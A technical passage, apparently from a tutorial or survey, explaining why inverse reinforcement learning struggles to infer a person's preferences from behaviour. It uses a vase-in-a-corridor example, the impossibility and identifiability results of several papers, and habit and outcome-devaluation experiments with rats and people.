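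These averages come from only 24 runs for each kind of mistake. The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The high average in the last row reflects a few very bad runs, the worst with a regret of 24.7. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err on the side of assuming too many options, since this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. That advice would not have helped with the locked door, where the observer made the milder mistake of assuming an option that was not available.

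### Things she did not know

A person may also never take an action because they don't know that it is available or what it leads to. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café without knowing that it has closed. An observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk, when she wanted a drink. The observer sees a preference for an action where there was a preference for an outcome, because she didn't get the drink and only the walk is left to explain her behaviour.

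Their other examples show that ignorance takes several forms. A person who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. If someone keeps forgetting her passwords, an algorithm that monitors her keyboard might infer that she enjoys resetting them.

A false belief of hers could lead the observer to any of the three readings of the vase. If she wrongly believes that the vase is fixed to the floor and can't break, her trips down the short way don't show that she is indifferent to its breaking. If she wrongly believes that the empty spot still holds a vase, she may go round it to protect the vase, and the observer will infer an act penalty. The cupboard test works only if she has seen that the vase is gone.

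Freedman and colleagues also tested a person with a more specific blind spot. She considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people tend to do when they hear the word "goal". The robot assumed that she had also considered stopping elsewhere. One path she never considered would have avoided the lava. The robot inferred that she had rejected it, and its regret was 0.666.

### Planners and rewards

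So far we have assumed that she chooses sensibly among the options she knows about. But people also make mistakes, and an observer who allows for mistakes must work out both what she wants and how she turns her wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the second unknown the *planner*, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of a person's skill, biases and confusion. Behaviour reveals only the policy, so every pair of planner and reward that produces that policy fits the behaviour equally well.

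For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. A planner that returns the policy whatever the reward is enough to prove this. The paper deals with policies without noise, so the table applies the idea to a person who always takes the long way.

| How she plans | What she wants | How a robot would serve that want |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses what is best in the long run | a whole vase | protect the vase |
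| Chooses what is worst in the long run | a broken vase | break the vase |
| Looks one step ahead and chooses the best | to take the long way | take the long way, vase or no vase |
| Looks one step ahead and chooses the worst | to take the short way | take the short way |
| Takes the long way whatever she wants | nothing | anything |

The third row pairs a short-sighted planner with the earlier reward of 1 for whatever action she takes. The last three rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. All five rows predict the same behaviour, so the difference matters only to a robot that is supposed to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues to show that if nothing is known about the planner, then whatever the robot does, some reward function consistent with her behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible.

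More observation does not help, since the paper already assumes that the observer knows her whole policy and can predict everything she will do. An observer who knew that she planned sensibly could learn a great deal from watching her pass the empty spot. If he doesn't know that, her behaviour also fits a short-sighted planner with one reward for the corridor with the vase and another for the corridor without it.

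### Why simplicity does not help

When many explanations fit, people often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Their argument has three steps.

1. Any pair that fits contains enough information to work out her policy, because one only has to run the planner on the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
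2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code produce each degenerate pair. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.
3. The pair that people would regard as correct contains more information than the policy. It also specifies which of her actions are mistakes, and how serious they are.

The paper proves the first two steps, assuming a reasonable programming language. The third is a conjecture, which the paper supports with evidence about people. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a buyer would have to include how strong this effect is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, both between and within cultures, and a person may change her mind when somebody argues with her.

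Preferring the simpler explanation also fails to rule out the second row of the table, in which she wants a broken vase and always takes the action that serves that goal worst. The second row differs from the first only by a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner, so the two descriptions are almost equally long.

### Replies to the argument

One objection to this measure is that the length of a program depends on the language, and one could invent a language in which the correct pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this objection themselves. They reply that a reasonable language should be able to express a minus sign or a search for the largest number in a few symbols, and that their proofs need nothing more. This reply is plausible but not conclusive, because there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

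Another response is to treat apparent mistakes as the best that a mind with limited time and memory can do, which would restrict the possible planners to those that use their resources well. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this restriction is extremely hard to apply in practice, and that it assumes people want roughly what evolution "wanted", which they regard as certainly false.

The most practical response accepts the argument and adds assumptions. People often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong, although the impossibility result applies to people's judgements too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a reasonable preference or a reasonable way to pursue one. Very few people would consider the second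 row of the table for long, even though it fits the data no worse than the others.

Even a mild assumption about the mistakes people make can strongly affect what an algorithm infers from inaction. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. One algorithm assumed that she chose well apart from random noise. After six days without work, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the algorithm attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned to about where it had started. A second algorithm, given the same data, allowed for the possibility that she gave too much weight to the present, as procrastinators do. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

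One can also try to learn the planner separately from the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the impossibility result concerns learning both together from one stream of behaviour. Shah and others tried to learn them in two steps in 2019, but found considerable practical difficulties. In the corridor, an observer might first watch her on errands whose purpose he knows, to see what kinds of mistakes she makes. He would then have to assume that she makes the same kinds around vases.

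### How much a slightly wrong model matters

No model of a person will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate therefore ask whether a slight error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. If it can, the problem may be insurmountable in practice, but if not, it may be manageable. For each standard model, they derive the exact conditions under which a person's behaviour can depart from the model without making the inferred reward wrong. They also cite a 2021 experimental study by Chan and colleagues, which found that wrong models could cause large errors in the reward and that these errors shrank as the models improved.

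The corridor shows why the answer depends on what one wants to know. An observer who only wants to know which way she prefers can be wrong about the noise in the softmax model by a factor of ten and will still conclude that she prefers the long way.

The inferred strength of the preference is less reliable. Suppose she would never knowingly break the vase, but on one trip in five she is distracted and picks one of the two ways at random. She then takes the short way on one trip in ten, and the observer infers a gap of 2.197, though her real gap might be 100. A robot that used the inferred value would break the vase for a gain of 3, even though she would not.

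The observer can also misjudge her reward by assuming the wrong discount factor. If she discounts by 0.9 and he assumes 0.99, he will count a whole vase as worth 99 times its reward per step instead of 9 times, and so infer a reward of 0.022 per step instead of 0.244. Each reward, combined with its discount factor, gives about the same value to the vase in the corridor, which stands forever, but a different value to a vase that somebody will throw away after one more step.

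Errors matter most when the observer has to divide a gap between two causes. Suppose she has to pay a fee to take the short way, and he knows the fee is worth 2 to her. The remaining 0.197 of the gap must then come from the vase, so he infers a small positive reward for each step with the vase whole. If he had assumed a noise of 0.9 instead of 1, he would have calculated a gap of 1.977, which is less than the fee, and concluded that she slightly prefers the vase broken.

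An observer can predict behaviour accurately and still make such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days in order to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could in principle be right every time, but a small mistake about how the task leads to the goal might bring its accuracy below 99%. An algorithm that selects the more accurate model would then choose the first, in which she likes the act and has no interest in the outcome.

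## What assumptions and changed surroundings can settle

An observer who wants to divide the gap of 2.197 between the walk and the vase has one equation for two unknowns:

p + 9w = 2.197

Here p is the penalty for walking the short way, and w is the reward for each step that begins with the vase whole. The observer can get a second equation by assuming something about what the walker could want, which takes no extra work but may be wrong. Or he can watch her in a different setting, which takes more work and helps only if she wants the same things there.

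### Assuming that only states matter

The simplest assumption is that rewards depend only on states. That makes p zero, so w is 0.244. For larger environments, Cao and colleagues work out when the same assumption lets an observer recover the reward of every state, up to an added constant. They call two states *linked* if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. When actions have deterministic effects, behaviour determines the rewards, up to that constant, if and only if all the states are linked.

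This is because she chooses by comparing the states she could go to next. From each link the observer learns one difference in value, and from a chain of links he learns the difference between its two ends. He can't compare states that no chain connects. Suppose that every morning leads to an evening and every evening to a morning, whatever she does. He could add 9 to the reward of every morning state and subtract 10 from the reward of every evening state. From any morning the discounted changes cancel, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and her choices stay the same, so he can never find out from them whether she prefers mornings.

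In the vase corridor, the two final states are linked because the start leads to both. Her behaviour therefore fixes the difference between their rewards, 0.244 per step. No state leads to the start, so it isn't linked to any other state, and her behaviour doesn't fix its reward, which could be −5 or +5. This doesn't matter while every trip begins there, but it would matter for a robot that could wait at the start.

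The result corrects a similar one that Fu and colleagues published in 2018. Cao and colleagues object that the earlier version left the role of actions unclear and that its condition is insufficient on some interpretations. Suppose the corridor had only one way through, which broke the vase half the time. The two final states would still be linked, but she would have no choice, so the observer would learn nothing. When chance affects the outcome, Cao and colleagues therefore also require at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states. If each way through might leave the vase whole, chipped or broken, two ways would give one equation for two unknown differences, so the corridor would need a third.

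This assumption simply excludes one of the answers to the question about the vase. Someone who walks round empty spots would also get a w of 0.244.

### Assuming that one action pays nothing

Economists conventionally give one reference action a payoff of zero, which led to the act penalty in the corridor. This convention affects some predictions but not others, and a firm's decisions to enter and leave a market show which ones.

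Suppose a firm pays an entry cost, earns an operating profit in every period it is active, including the first, and receives an exit value when it leaves, for instance by selling its machines. It follows the softmax rule with a noise of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, as in the corridor. An economist sees only how often the firm enters and how often it stays, so she has two numbers from which to estimate three unknowns.

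| | Operating profit | Entry cost | Exit value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.4 | 4 | 2 |
| Exit value set to zero | 0.2 | 2 | 0 |

With the values in either row, the firm enters 30% of the time when it is out of the market and stays 76% of the time when it is in. With the true values, it pays 2 more to enter than in the other row, earns 0.2 more in each period and gets 2 more when it leaves. After discounting, the extra profit and exit value exactly offset the extra entry cost, however long the firm stays.

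Suppose a government wants more firms to enter. If it offers a flat grant of 1, entry rises to 42% in both rows. If it instead pays half the entry cost, entry rises to 55% under the true values but only to 42% in the other row, because half the cost is 2 under the true values and 1 in the other row. An economist who had set the exit value to zero for convenience would therefore underestimate the subsidy's effect, and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

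Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2014), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, showed that the usual data cannot separate these three quantities. Some predictions don't depend on the convention, but for others they found biases large enough to reverse the sign of a policy's estimated effect. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, developed a general way to determine which predictions the data support.

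The corridor example gives predictions of both kinds. If somebody charges her a toll worth 1 for taking the long way, the gap falls to 1.197 and she takes the long way 77% of the time, whatever the split between p and w. A known payment changes the total but not the split, so an observer can't learn the split by paying or charging her in the same corridor, however many amounts he tries. To learn it, he has to change what the ways lead to or how much the future counts.

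### Watching someone with a shorter future

Cao and colleagues' second theorem concerns two softmax agents who have the same reward but different discount factors or surroundings. If the two settings differ enough, at most one reward fits both agents, apart from an added constant. The theorem also covers one person observed twice.

The exact condition concerns potential shaping, which here changes a reward by u(s) − γE[u(s′)], for some function u of the state. The two settings are *value-distinguishing* if

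u(s) − γE[u(s′)] = ũ(s) − γ̃Ẽ[ũ(s′)] for every state and action

holds only when u or ũ is constant, where the tilde marks the second setting. In other words, no change to the reward, other than an added constant, goes unnoticed in both settings.

Suppose her discount factor were 0.5 instead of 0.9. Seen from the start, a vase that stays whole for ever would be worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 times its reward per step, instead of 9 times. The gap would then be p + w instead of p + 9w. With only the act penalty, she would still take the long way 90% of the time, because the penalty comes at once. With only the outcome reward, the gap would be 0.244 and she would take it 56% of the time. The difference between the gaps in the two settings is 8w, so the percentage in the second setting determines both w and p. If she took the long way 75% of the time, w would be 0.137 and p would be 0.961.

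The corridor doesn't quite meet the theorem's condition, because the reward at the start can still take any value, as it could under the assumption that only states matter. But its value doesn't affect whether she minds the walk or the loss of the vase.

An observer can't directly change how much a person cares about the future, but can look for occasions when her future in the house is shorter. If there is a 4 in 9 chance before each new step that she will move out for good, and she doesn't care what happens to the vase afterwards, her effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

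A known moving date also makes it possible to tell the two preferences apart. The table gives the share of trips on which she takes the long way, by the number of steps she will spend in the final state before she leaves.

| Steps left after the walk | Act penalty | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 55% |
| 5 | 90% | 71% |
| 20 | 90% | 87% |
| No end | 90% | 90% |

Cao and colleagues prove a general result about deadlines, which extends work from 2021 to environments with chance. The way her behaviour changes as the deadline approaches determines her reward up to a constant if the reward is the same at every moment, the observer knows what the final state is worth to her, and her actions can lead to sufficiently varied paths. If her reward may also change over that time, the original ambiguity returns. The first two conditions could easily fail for someone who is moving out. Her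 reward may change because she becomes careless about everything in her last week, and the observer may not know whether she hopes the next tenants will enjoy the vase.

The two settings also need to differ by more than the theorem's condition requires. With an outcome reward and 100 trips in each setting, comparing discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 gives w = 0.244 with a typical error of about 0.05. Comparing 0.9 with 0.89 also meets the condition, but the typical error is about 0.5, twice the size of w. The observer would need about a hundred times as many trips to match the precision of the first comparison. Cao and colleagues note more generally that their equations can have a unique solution and still magnify small errors in the estimated policy.

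### An unbreakable vase

An observer who can't shorten her future can instead change what her actions lead to. Suppose he replaces the vase with an unbreakable one and makes sure she knows. Both ways now end with a whole vase, so w drops out and the gap is p alone.

The three readings give the same predictions as for the vase in a cupboard, 90% for the act penalty and 50% for the other two. A share between 50% and 90% indicates a mixture. For example, a share of 75% gives p = ln 3 = 1.099, half of 2.197. The other half must come from w, which is then 0.122 per step. If the act penalty and the outcome reward are the only possible causes, 75% therefore means an equal mixture of the two.

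This test can't distinguish the causation penalty from the outcome reward, since both predict 50%. Shortening the future can separate them if the causation penalty is applied when the vase breaks, as it is in this example.

| Reading | Original corridor | Discount factor of 0.5 | Unbreakable vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act penalty | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Causation penalty | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Outcome reward | 90% | 56% | 50% |

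Together, the two tests separate all three readings, but a causation penalty violates an assumption of Cao and colleagues' theorem. The theorem assumes that the reward is a fixed number for each action in each state. A causation penalty gives "short" a value of −2.197 when the vase can break and zero when it can't, although the state and the action have the same names in both settings. An observer who applied the theorem to the original corridor and the unbreakable vase would get p = 0 and w = 0.244, and would wrongly conclude that she wanted the vase whole. He would discover the mistake only if he also watched her with a shorter future, where she would take the long way 90% of the time instead of the 56% he would predict from those values.

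### Choosing the settings

An observer who can choose many new settings should learn faster than one who sees only a single new setting. For example, a psychologist can rearrange a mouse's maze, and an engineer can ask a driver to cross different kinds of terrain. Amin and Singh studied this kind of experiment for agents who always choose the best action and whose rewards depend only on states. Each observation rules out some of the rewards that fit the earlier ones. If the observer can give the actions any effects he likes, the number of experiments he needs is small and grows with the logarithm of the precision he wants. These experiments determine the reward up to an added constant and a positive multiple. If he has to choose from a given list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is nearly optimal.

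*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) contains a short proof, using binary search, for a related case in which the observer can also add known rewards. In each state, the person can either stay or move to a reference state whose reward is set to zero. Suppose being in a room with a whole vase is worth 0.244 per step to her, and the reference state is a room with a broken vase.

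1. With no added reward she stays, so the whole vase is worth at least 0.
2. With a charge of 0.5 per step for staying she leaves, so it is worth at most 0.5.
3. With a charge of 0.25 she leaves again, so it is worth at most 0.25.
4. With a charge of 0.125 she stays, so it is worth between 0.125 and 0.25.

If the observer knows at first only that the value lies between −1 and 1, ten such tasks narrow it to a range of 0.002. He can search for the values of all the states at once, so a larger house doesn't require more tasks. The charges also provide a unit of measurement, which fixes the positive multiple that Amin and Singh had to leave open.

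The search is efficient because it assumes that only states matter, but that assumption can still produce wrong answers. Someone who is indifferent to vases but dislikes each walk between the rooms by 2.197 would give up as much as 0.22 per step to avoid the walk. The algorithm would instead assign that 0.22 per step to her having a whole vase. Choosing the tasks cleverly doesn't help if staying with the vase also means avoiding the walk in every task.

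Household robots usually can't choose their tasks, so Amin and colleagues also consider a robot that has to take whatever tasks come. It proposes a plan for each task, and the person shows it a better one only if the robot's plan is worse for her by more than some tolerance ε. The robot keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere in many dimensions) of possible rewards and acts on the reward at the centre. Each correction rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the robot encloses the remaining half in a new, smaller one.

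If the reward has d unknown numbers and the tolerance is ε, the robot makes at most about 2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d/ε) such mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. For ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, the limit is 1,065 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than some multiple of d × ln(1/ε) mistakes, so the worst-case number must grow with the number of unknowns.

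This limits how many mistakes the robot makes, but the robot may still never learn her reward. If every task is the original corridor, it can copy her first demonstration and never surprise her again, while p and w remain as uncertain as before. The limit also doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen. After a thousand uneventful trips, the robot might meet its first unbreakable vase or its first cat and make a mistake.

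### Checking whether the settings differ enough

Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check directly because it concerns every possible pair of functions u and ũ. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn it into a calculation. They write the two sets of equations as one matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of independent equations. With n states, the two settings determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1.

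In the corridor with the breakable and the unbreakable vase, the rank is 4, but three states require a rank of 5. The missing equation is the one for the start state's reward. To get it, the observer would need a setting in which some action leads back to the start.

Rolland and colleagues tried the calculation on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions each, and every pair had the full rank of 35. It also succeeded on a 100-square grid where the agent's moves were partly random, both when the two environments differed in the amount of randomness and when they differed only in the discount factor. Two environments are therefore often enough when actions have random and varied effects. Actions in real environments may not have such effects, and the observer usually has to estimate what each action does. Small errors in those estimates can make a matrix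 appear to have full rank when it doesn't, so Rolland and colleagues also give a stricter test that allows for such errors.

They prove that some rewards can't be identified however many settings the observer uses. If part of the state changes in a way the person being observed can't affect, her behaviour can't reveal how much she likes it. For example, she might love rain or hate it, but as long as she can't affect the weather, adding any amount to the reward of every rainy state leaves her choices the same.

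Rolland and colleagues show that an observer may be able to predict what an agent would do even without knowing its reward. Two observed settings *generalise* to a third if every reward that fits the agent's behaviour in the first two also leads to the right behaviour in the third. This happens exactly when the observer would learn nothing new about the reward by watching the agent in the third setting. In a 400-state grid with a changing wind, observing four agents under different wind patterns was enough to train a new agent for other wind patterns, although the reward remained unknown.

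A model of a firm's investment had the same problem, because the firm could not control shocks to its productivity. Rolland and colleagues added the assumption that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, existing capital and the amount invested. Observations from the two settings then determined all three weights exactly. In the corridor, assuming that only p and w matter plays the same role, since it leaves no separate reward for the start.

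Observing more people in the same setting is a poor substitute for observing behaviour in a second setting. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer rewards from several imperfect demonstrators in one fixed environment. The observer states how far from optimal each demonstrator's behaviour could be, and keeps only the rewards that fit all these limits. Adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the stated limits are right, this set can come close to the one a perfect demonstrator would have left, even if no demonstrator is nearly perfect.

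A perfect demonstrator in the vase corridor would still leave both readings in the set. Everyone who walks there faces the same total, p + 9w, so we can use their mistakes to bound that total but not to separate p from w.

### Whether she wants the same things in both settings

Every comparison between settings depends on the assumption that her reward stays the same. Amin and colleagues divide the reward into a known part that belongs to the task and an unknown part that belongs to the person, such as her concern for her health or her moral principles, and they explicitly assume that the personal part never changes. Their theorems are correct given that assumption, but they can't prove that it holds for a particular woman and her vase.

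It could fail for ordinary reasons, such as habit. Suppose she wants the vase whole and has no objection to the walk. After the observer replaces the vase with an unbreakable one, she goes the long way out of habit on half of her trips. On the other half, she realises that the route no longer matters and chooses each way equally often. She therefore takes the long way 75% of the time, and the observer wrongly concludes that half of her original preference was about the walk. If he kept watching, he might see the share fall towards 50% as the habit faded, whereas a real dislike of the walk would last.

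She may also care about the new vase differently. If the old one was her grandmother's and the unbreakable one is plastic, "vase whole" is no longer the same state to her, though the observer still describes it the same way. His error would do no harm in this test, because the plastic vase stays whole whichever way she goes. But if he had replaced the old vase with a cheap breakable one, she might have taken the short way more often, and he would have concluded that she had never cared much about vases.

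Two settings can't reveal such failures in the corridor, because two equations with two unknowns always have a solution, but a third setting provides a check. If she takes the long way 90% of the time in the original corridor and 75% with the unbreakable vase, then p is 1.099 and w is 0.122, and with a discount factor of 0.5 she should take it 77% of the time. If she takes it much more or less often than that, no fixed pair of weights accounts for her behaviour, and the observer has to question the premise or his description of the states. If she takes it about that often, the premise has passed one test.

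Skalse and Abate show that letting the reward depend on the next state, as well as on the state and action, makes no difference within one environment but matters a great deal across two. In the original corridor, the short way never ends with a whole vase, so the reward for taking it and ending with one could be −1,000 or +1,000. The unbreakable vase makes that step possible. Her choices now depend on a reward that played no part in her earlier ones, so the observer can no longer subtract one equation from the other. A causation penalty has this form if the short way earns −2.197 when it ends with a broken vase and nothing when it ends with a whole one.

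Skalse and Abate conclude that a reward learned in one environment carries no guarantee of accuracy in another, however similar the two are. The same is true when the discount factor changes, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. In both cases, some rewards that fit the observed behaviour are as far apart as possible in the new setting, by Skalse and Abate's measure of distance.

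In the corridor, such a small change can have a large effect when two strong preferences nearly cancel. Suppose w is 10, and she enjoys the short way so much that p is −87.8. The total is still 2.197, so she takes the long way 90% of the time. If her discount factor fell from 0.9 to 0.89, the total would become −6.9 and she would take the long way on one trip in a thousand. Hardly anyone has preferences this strong and this evenly balanced. If the observer assumes that she neither enjoys the walk nor wants the vase broken, so that p and w are both at least zero, every reward that fits her behaviour predicts that she would still take the long way between 88% and 90% of the time after the same change. The lack of a guarantee is therefore a result about the worst case, which a mild assumption about what people want can exclude.

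### When the ambiguity does no harm

An observer doesn't always need to know which reward a person is acting on. Under Skalse and Abate's precise criterion, the ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data equally well lead to the same result in the intended use.

A robot that will walk only in the original corridor meets this criterion, whether or not there is a toll. A robot that has to pass an empty spot does not meet it, because its instructions there depend only on p.

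The criterion also applies to what the observer records. Suppose he watches a strict maximiser and learns every optimal action in each state, including ties. According to Skalse and Abate, that is enough to build a robot that acts optimally in the same environment. It is generally not enough to rank the other actions, so the robot would have no basis for choosing among them if the best ones became unavailable. If the agent always picks the same one of several equally good actions, the record doesn't even determine which actions are optimal.

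Skalse and Abate also prove that anything computed from ambiguous data inherits the ambiguity. The values of the two ways already combine p and w, so no algorithm can separate p from w using the record of her trips.

The observer often doesn't need to know exactly how much of a person's preference is about the act and how much is about the outcome. Suppose a robot that always takes the better way has to pass a vase that breaks on only half of the trips that go the short way. The gap in favour of the long way is now p + 4.5w, which is 2.197 for the act penalty, 1.099 for the outcome reward and somewhere in between for any mixture of the two. All of these values are positive, so the robot can correctly take the long way without knowing why she takes it. This assumes that neither p nor w is negative. If she might enjoy the walk, p could be −3 and w could be 0.577. She would still take the long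 way 90% of the time in the original corridor, but the new gap would be −0.40 and the robot should take the short way.

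## Experiments that changed the outcome and kept the action

Psychologists have run tests like the unbreakable vase on rats and people for more than forty years, and computer scientists now run them on trained agents. The experimenter lets a subject learn that an action leads to an outcome, then spoils the outcome or moves it somewhere else, and watches whether the subject repeats the action or adapts to the change. Researchers call such a test a *probe*.

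Moving the outcome to the other action distinguishes the two preferences better than removing the outcome. With an unbreakable vase, the act penalty predicts that a woman takes the long way on 90% of trips and the outcome reward predicts 50%, so a single trip that way is only 1.8 times as likely under the act penalty. If the observer instead moves the breakable vase to the long way, the act penalty still predicts 90% but the outcome reward predicts only 10%, so a single trip that way is nine times as likely under the act penalty. The difference matters when an experimenter can test each subject only once or twice.

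### Food that makes a rat ill

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. They also gave the rats another food that did not depend on pressing. They then made some rats ill after they ate the earned food, and others after they ate the free food. When the rats went back to the lever, those that had turned against the earned food pressed less. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone does not explain the difference.

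The lever delivered nothing during the test. If it had still delivered pellets, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant, and a fall in pressing would have shown only that rats learn from bad experiences. Without pellets, the rats had to combine two things they already knew, that pressing produced the pellets and that the pellets were now unpleasant. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), passing the test requires the subject to know what the action leads to and to be able to judge that outcome by its present needs.

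During the test, the rats also learn that pressing the lever no longer produces a reward. All of them will eventually stop pressing, so the informative result is the difference between the groups before that happens.

The vase corridor shows how much learning during a test can distort the result. Suppose the woman has only the outcome reward, and the observer forgets to tell her that the new vase is unbreakable. She keeps taking the long way 90% of the time until she first takes the short way and sees the vase survive. After that, she takes each way half the time. Over 20 trips, she takes the long way 68% of the time on average. An observer who treated all 20 trips alike would wrongly attribute about a third of the gap of 2.197 to a dislike of the walk.

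Adams reported in 1982 that the result depended on how long the rats had trained. After much longer training, rats kept pressing the lever even though the food had become unpleasant to them. Researchers call such behaviour a *habit*, meaning that the sight of the lever triggers the press regardless of what pressing it produces.

A habit can persist without any preference for the act. An overtrained rat may press the lever without enjoying it, just as a person may type an old password by mistake without liking to type it. An IRL method could still fit the rat's behaviour with a positive reward for pressing, since a reward on actions can fit any behaviour, but a robot that acted on that reward would seek out levers to press. Showing that a subject ignores the outcome is therefore evidence against an outcome preference, but it does not establish a preference about the act.

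### Turning right or going to the food

A rat that always starts from the same end of a cross-shaped maze and always finds food in the same arm can learn either to go to a certain place in the room or to make a certain turn. Packard and McGaugh (1996), in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*, told these apart by starting the rat from the opposite end, so that the usual turn led away from the usual place.

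The rats had four training trials a day for 14 days, with a single probe trial on day 8 and another on day 16. On the first probe, rats given no drug went to the place where the food had been. On the second, they made the same turn as in training, which took them to the wrong arm. An observer who watched only the training trials would have missed this change, because in those trials the same turn led to the food every time.

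Packard and McGaugh also injected some of the rats with lidocaine, an anaesthetic, to temporarily silence either the hippocampus, which is important for memory of places, or the caudate nucleus, which is important for learned responses.

| Injection | Day 8 | Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | place | turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | no preference | turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | place | place |

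In the last entry, rats with a silenced caudate nucleus went to the correct place on day 16, so they still knew where the food was. The untreated rats presumably knew it too, but the ordinary probe missed this because the learned turn controlled what they did. A subject can thus have both tendencies while its behaviour shows only the stronger one, and in this experiment the weaker one showed only after an intervention in the brain.

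Packard and McGaugh tested the rats in a room with visible landmarks, and the rats learned which place to go to before they learned which way to turn. In a room without landmarks, a rat would have fewer cues to where it was, and its choice on day 8 might reflect the room more than how rats learn.

With only one trial per animal, a mixed result also doesn't show whether each animal has both preferences or some animals have one and the rest have the other. Suppose 100 women each pass the unbreakable vase once, and 75 of them take the long way. Each woman's preference might be split equally between the walk and the vase. Alternatively, 62 or 63 of them might have only the act penalty and the rest only the outcome reward, which would produce the same 75 trips on average. Testing each woman many times would distinguish these cases, but it would also give her more time to learn during the test.

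### Five attempts to create habits in people

Until 2018 only one experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to the value of an outcome. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people, some for one day and others for three, to press keys for two snacks, then let them eat one snack until they were tired of it. The three-day group kept pressing for the snack they no longer wanted.

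De Wit and colleagues tried to produce this effect in five experiments run from 2011 to 2016. In two, people pressed foot pedals to avoid a mild shock or an unpleasant noise. In another, they pressed keys to win imaginary coins. The last two closely followed the procedure of Tricomi and colleagues. The odds in the table compare how well the data fit an effect of longer training with how well they fit no effect.

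| Outcome | People | Shorter training | Longer training | How it lost its value | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials | disconnected electrode | 1.8 to 1 against |
| Noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials | removed earpiece | 1.4 to 1 for |
| Coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials | a "stock market crash" | 4.0 to 1 against |
| Snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses | eating until tired of it | 4.0 to 1 against |
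| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses | eating until tired of it | 3.7 to 1 against |

In the shock experiment, people cut their responses to the warning for the disconnected wrist by 74% on average, and to the warning for the other wrist by only 2%. Longer training made no clear difference. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, but the effect did not grow with training. People who trained on two days were, if anything, more sensitive to the missing earpiece than those who trained for one long day.

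None of these odds is overwhelming. De Wit and colleagues accept that more training might have produced a habit, and mention a diary study in which people took between 18 and 254 days to form a new one, with an average of 66. They also suggest that their repeated instructions may have kept people alert to what they were pressing for. The original experiment was run in a noisy brain scanner, which may have had the opposite effect.

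The experimenters checked whether people had noticed the change. After the shock test, both groups were fairly sure that the disconnected side was safe, with average ratings of 86 and 83 out of 100. Without such a check, an experimenter could mistake someone who missed the change for someone who didn't care about it. The Amsterdam experiment also tested whether people had understood the task, by telling them to press only for the snack they preferred. Out of 27 chances with each picture, people then pressed 22 times for the preferred snack and fewer than three times for the other. Some of the pressing for unwanted snacks in the earlier test may therefore have come from uncertainty about what the experimenter expected.

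The probe also can't show why someone fails it. A person who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit, or may be poor at working out what the response leads to. Earlier studies had found that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder fail such probes more often, and many researchers took this as a sign of strong habits. De Wit and colleagues favour the explanation that these patients are poor at working out what the response leads to. In one of those studies, the patients' failures correlated with how well they knew which response led to which outcome, but not with how well they knew which response went with which signal.

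Outside the laboratory, habits appear to depend on the place. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room. An observer who saw them only at the cinema might have concluded that they liked the act of eating popcorn, regardless of its taste.

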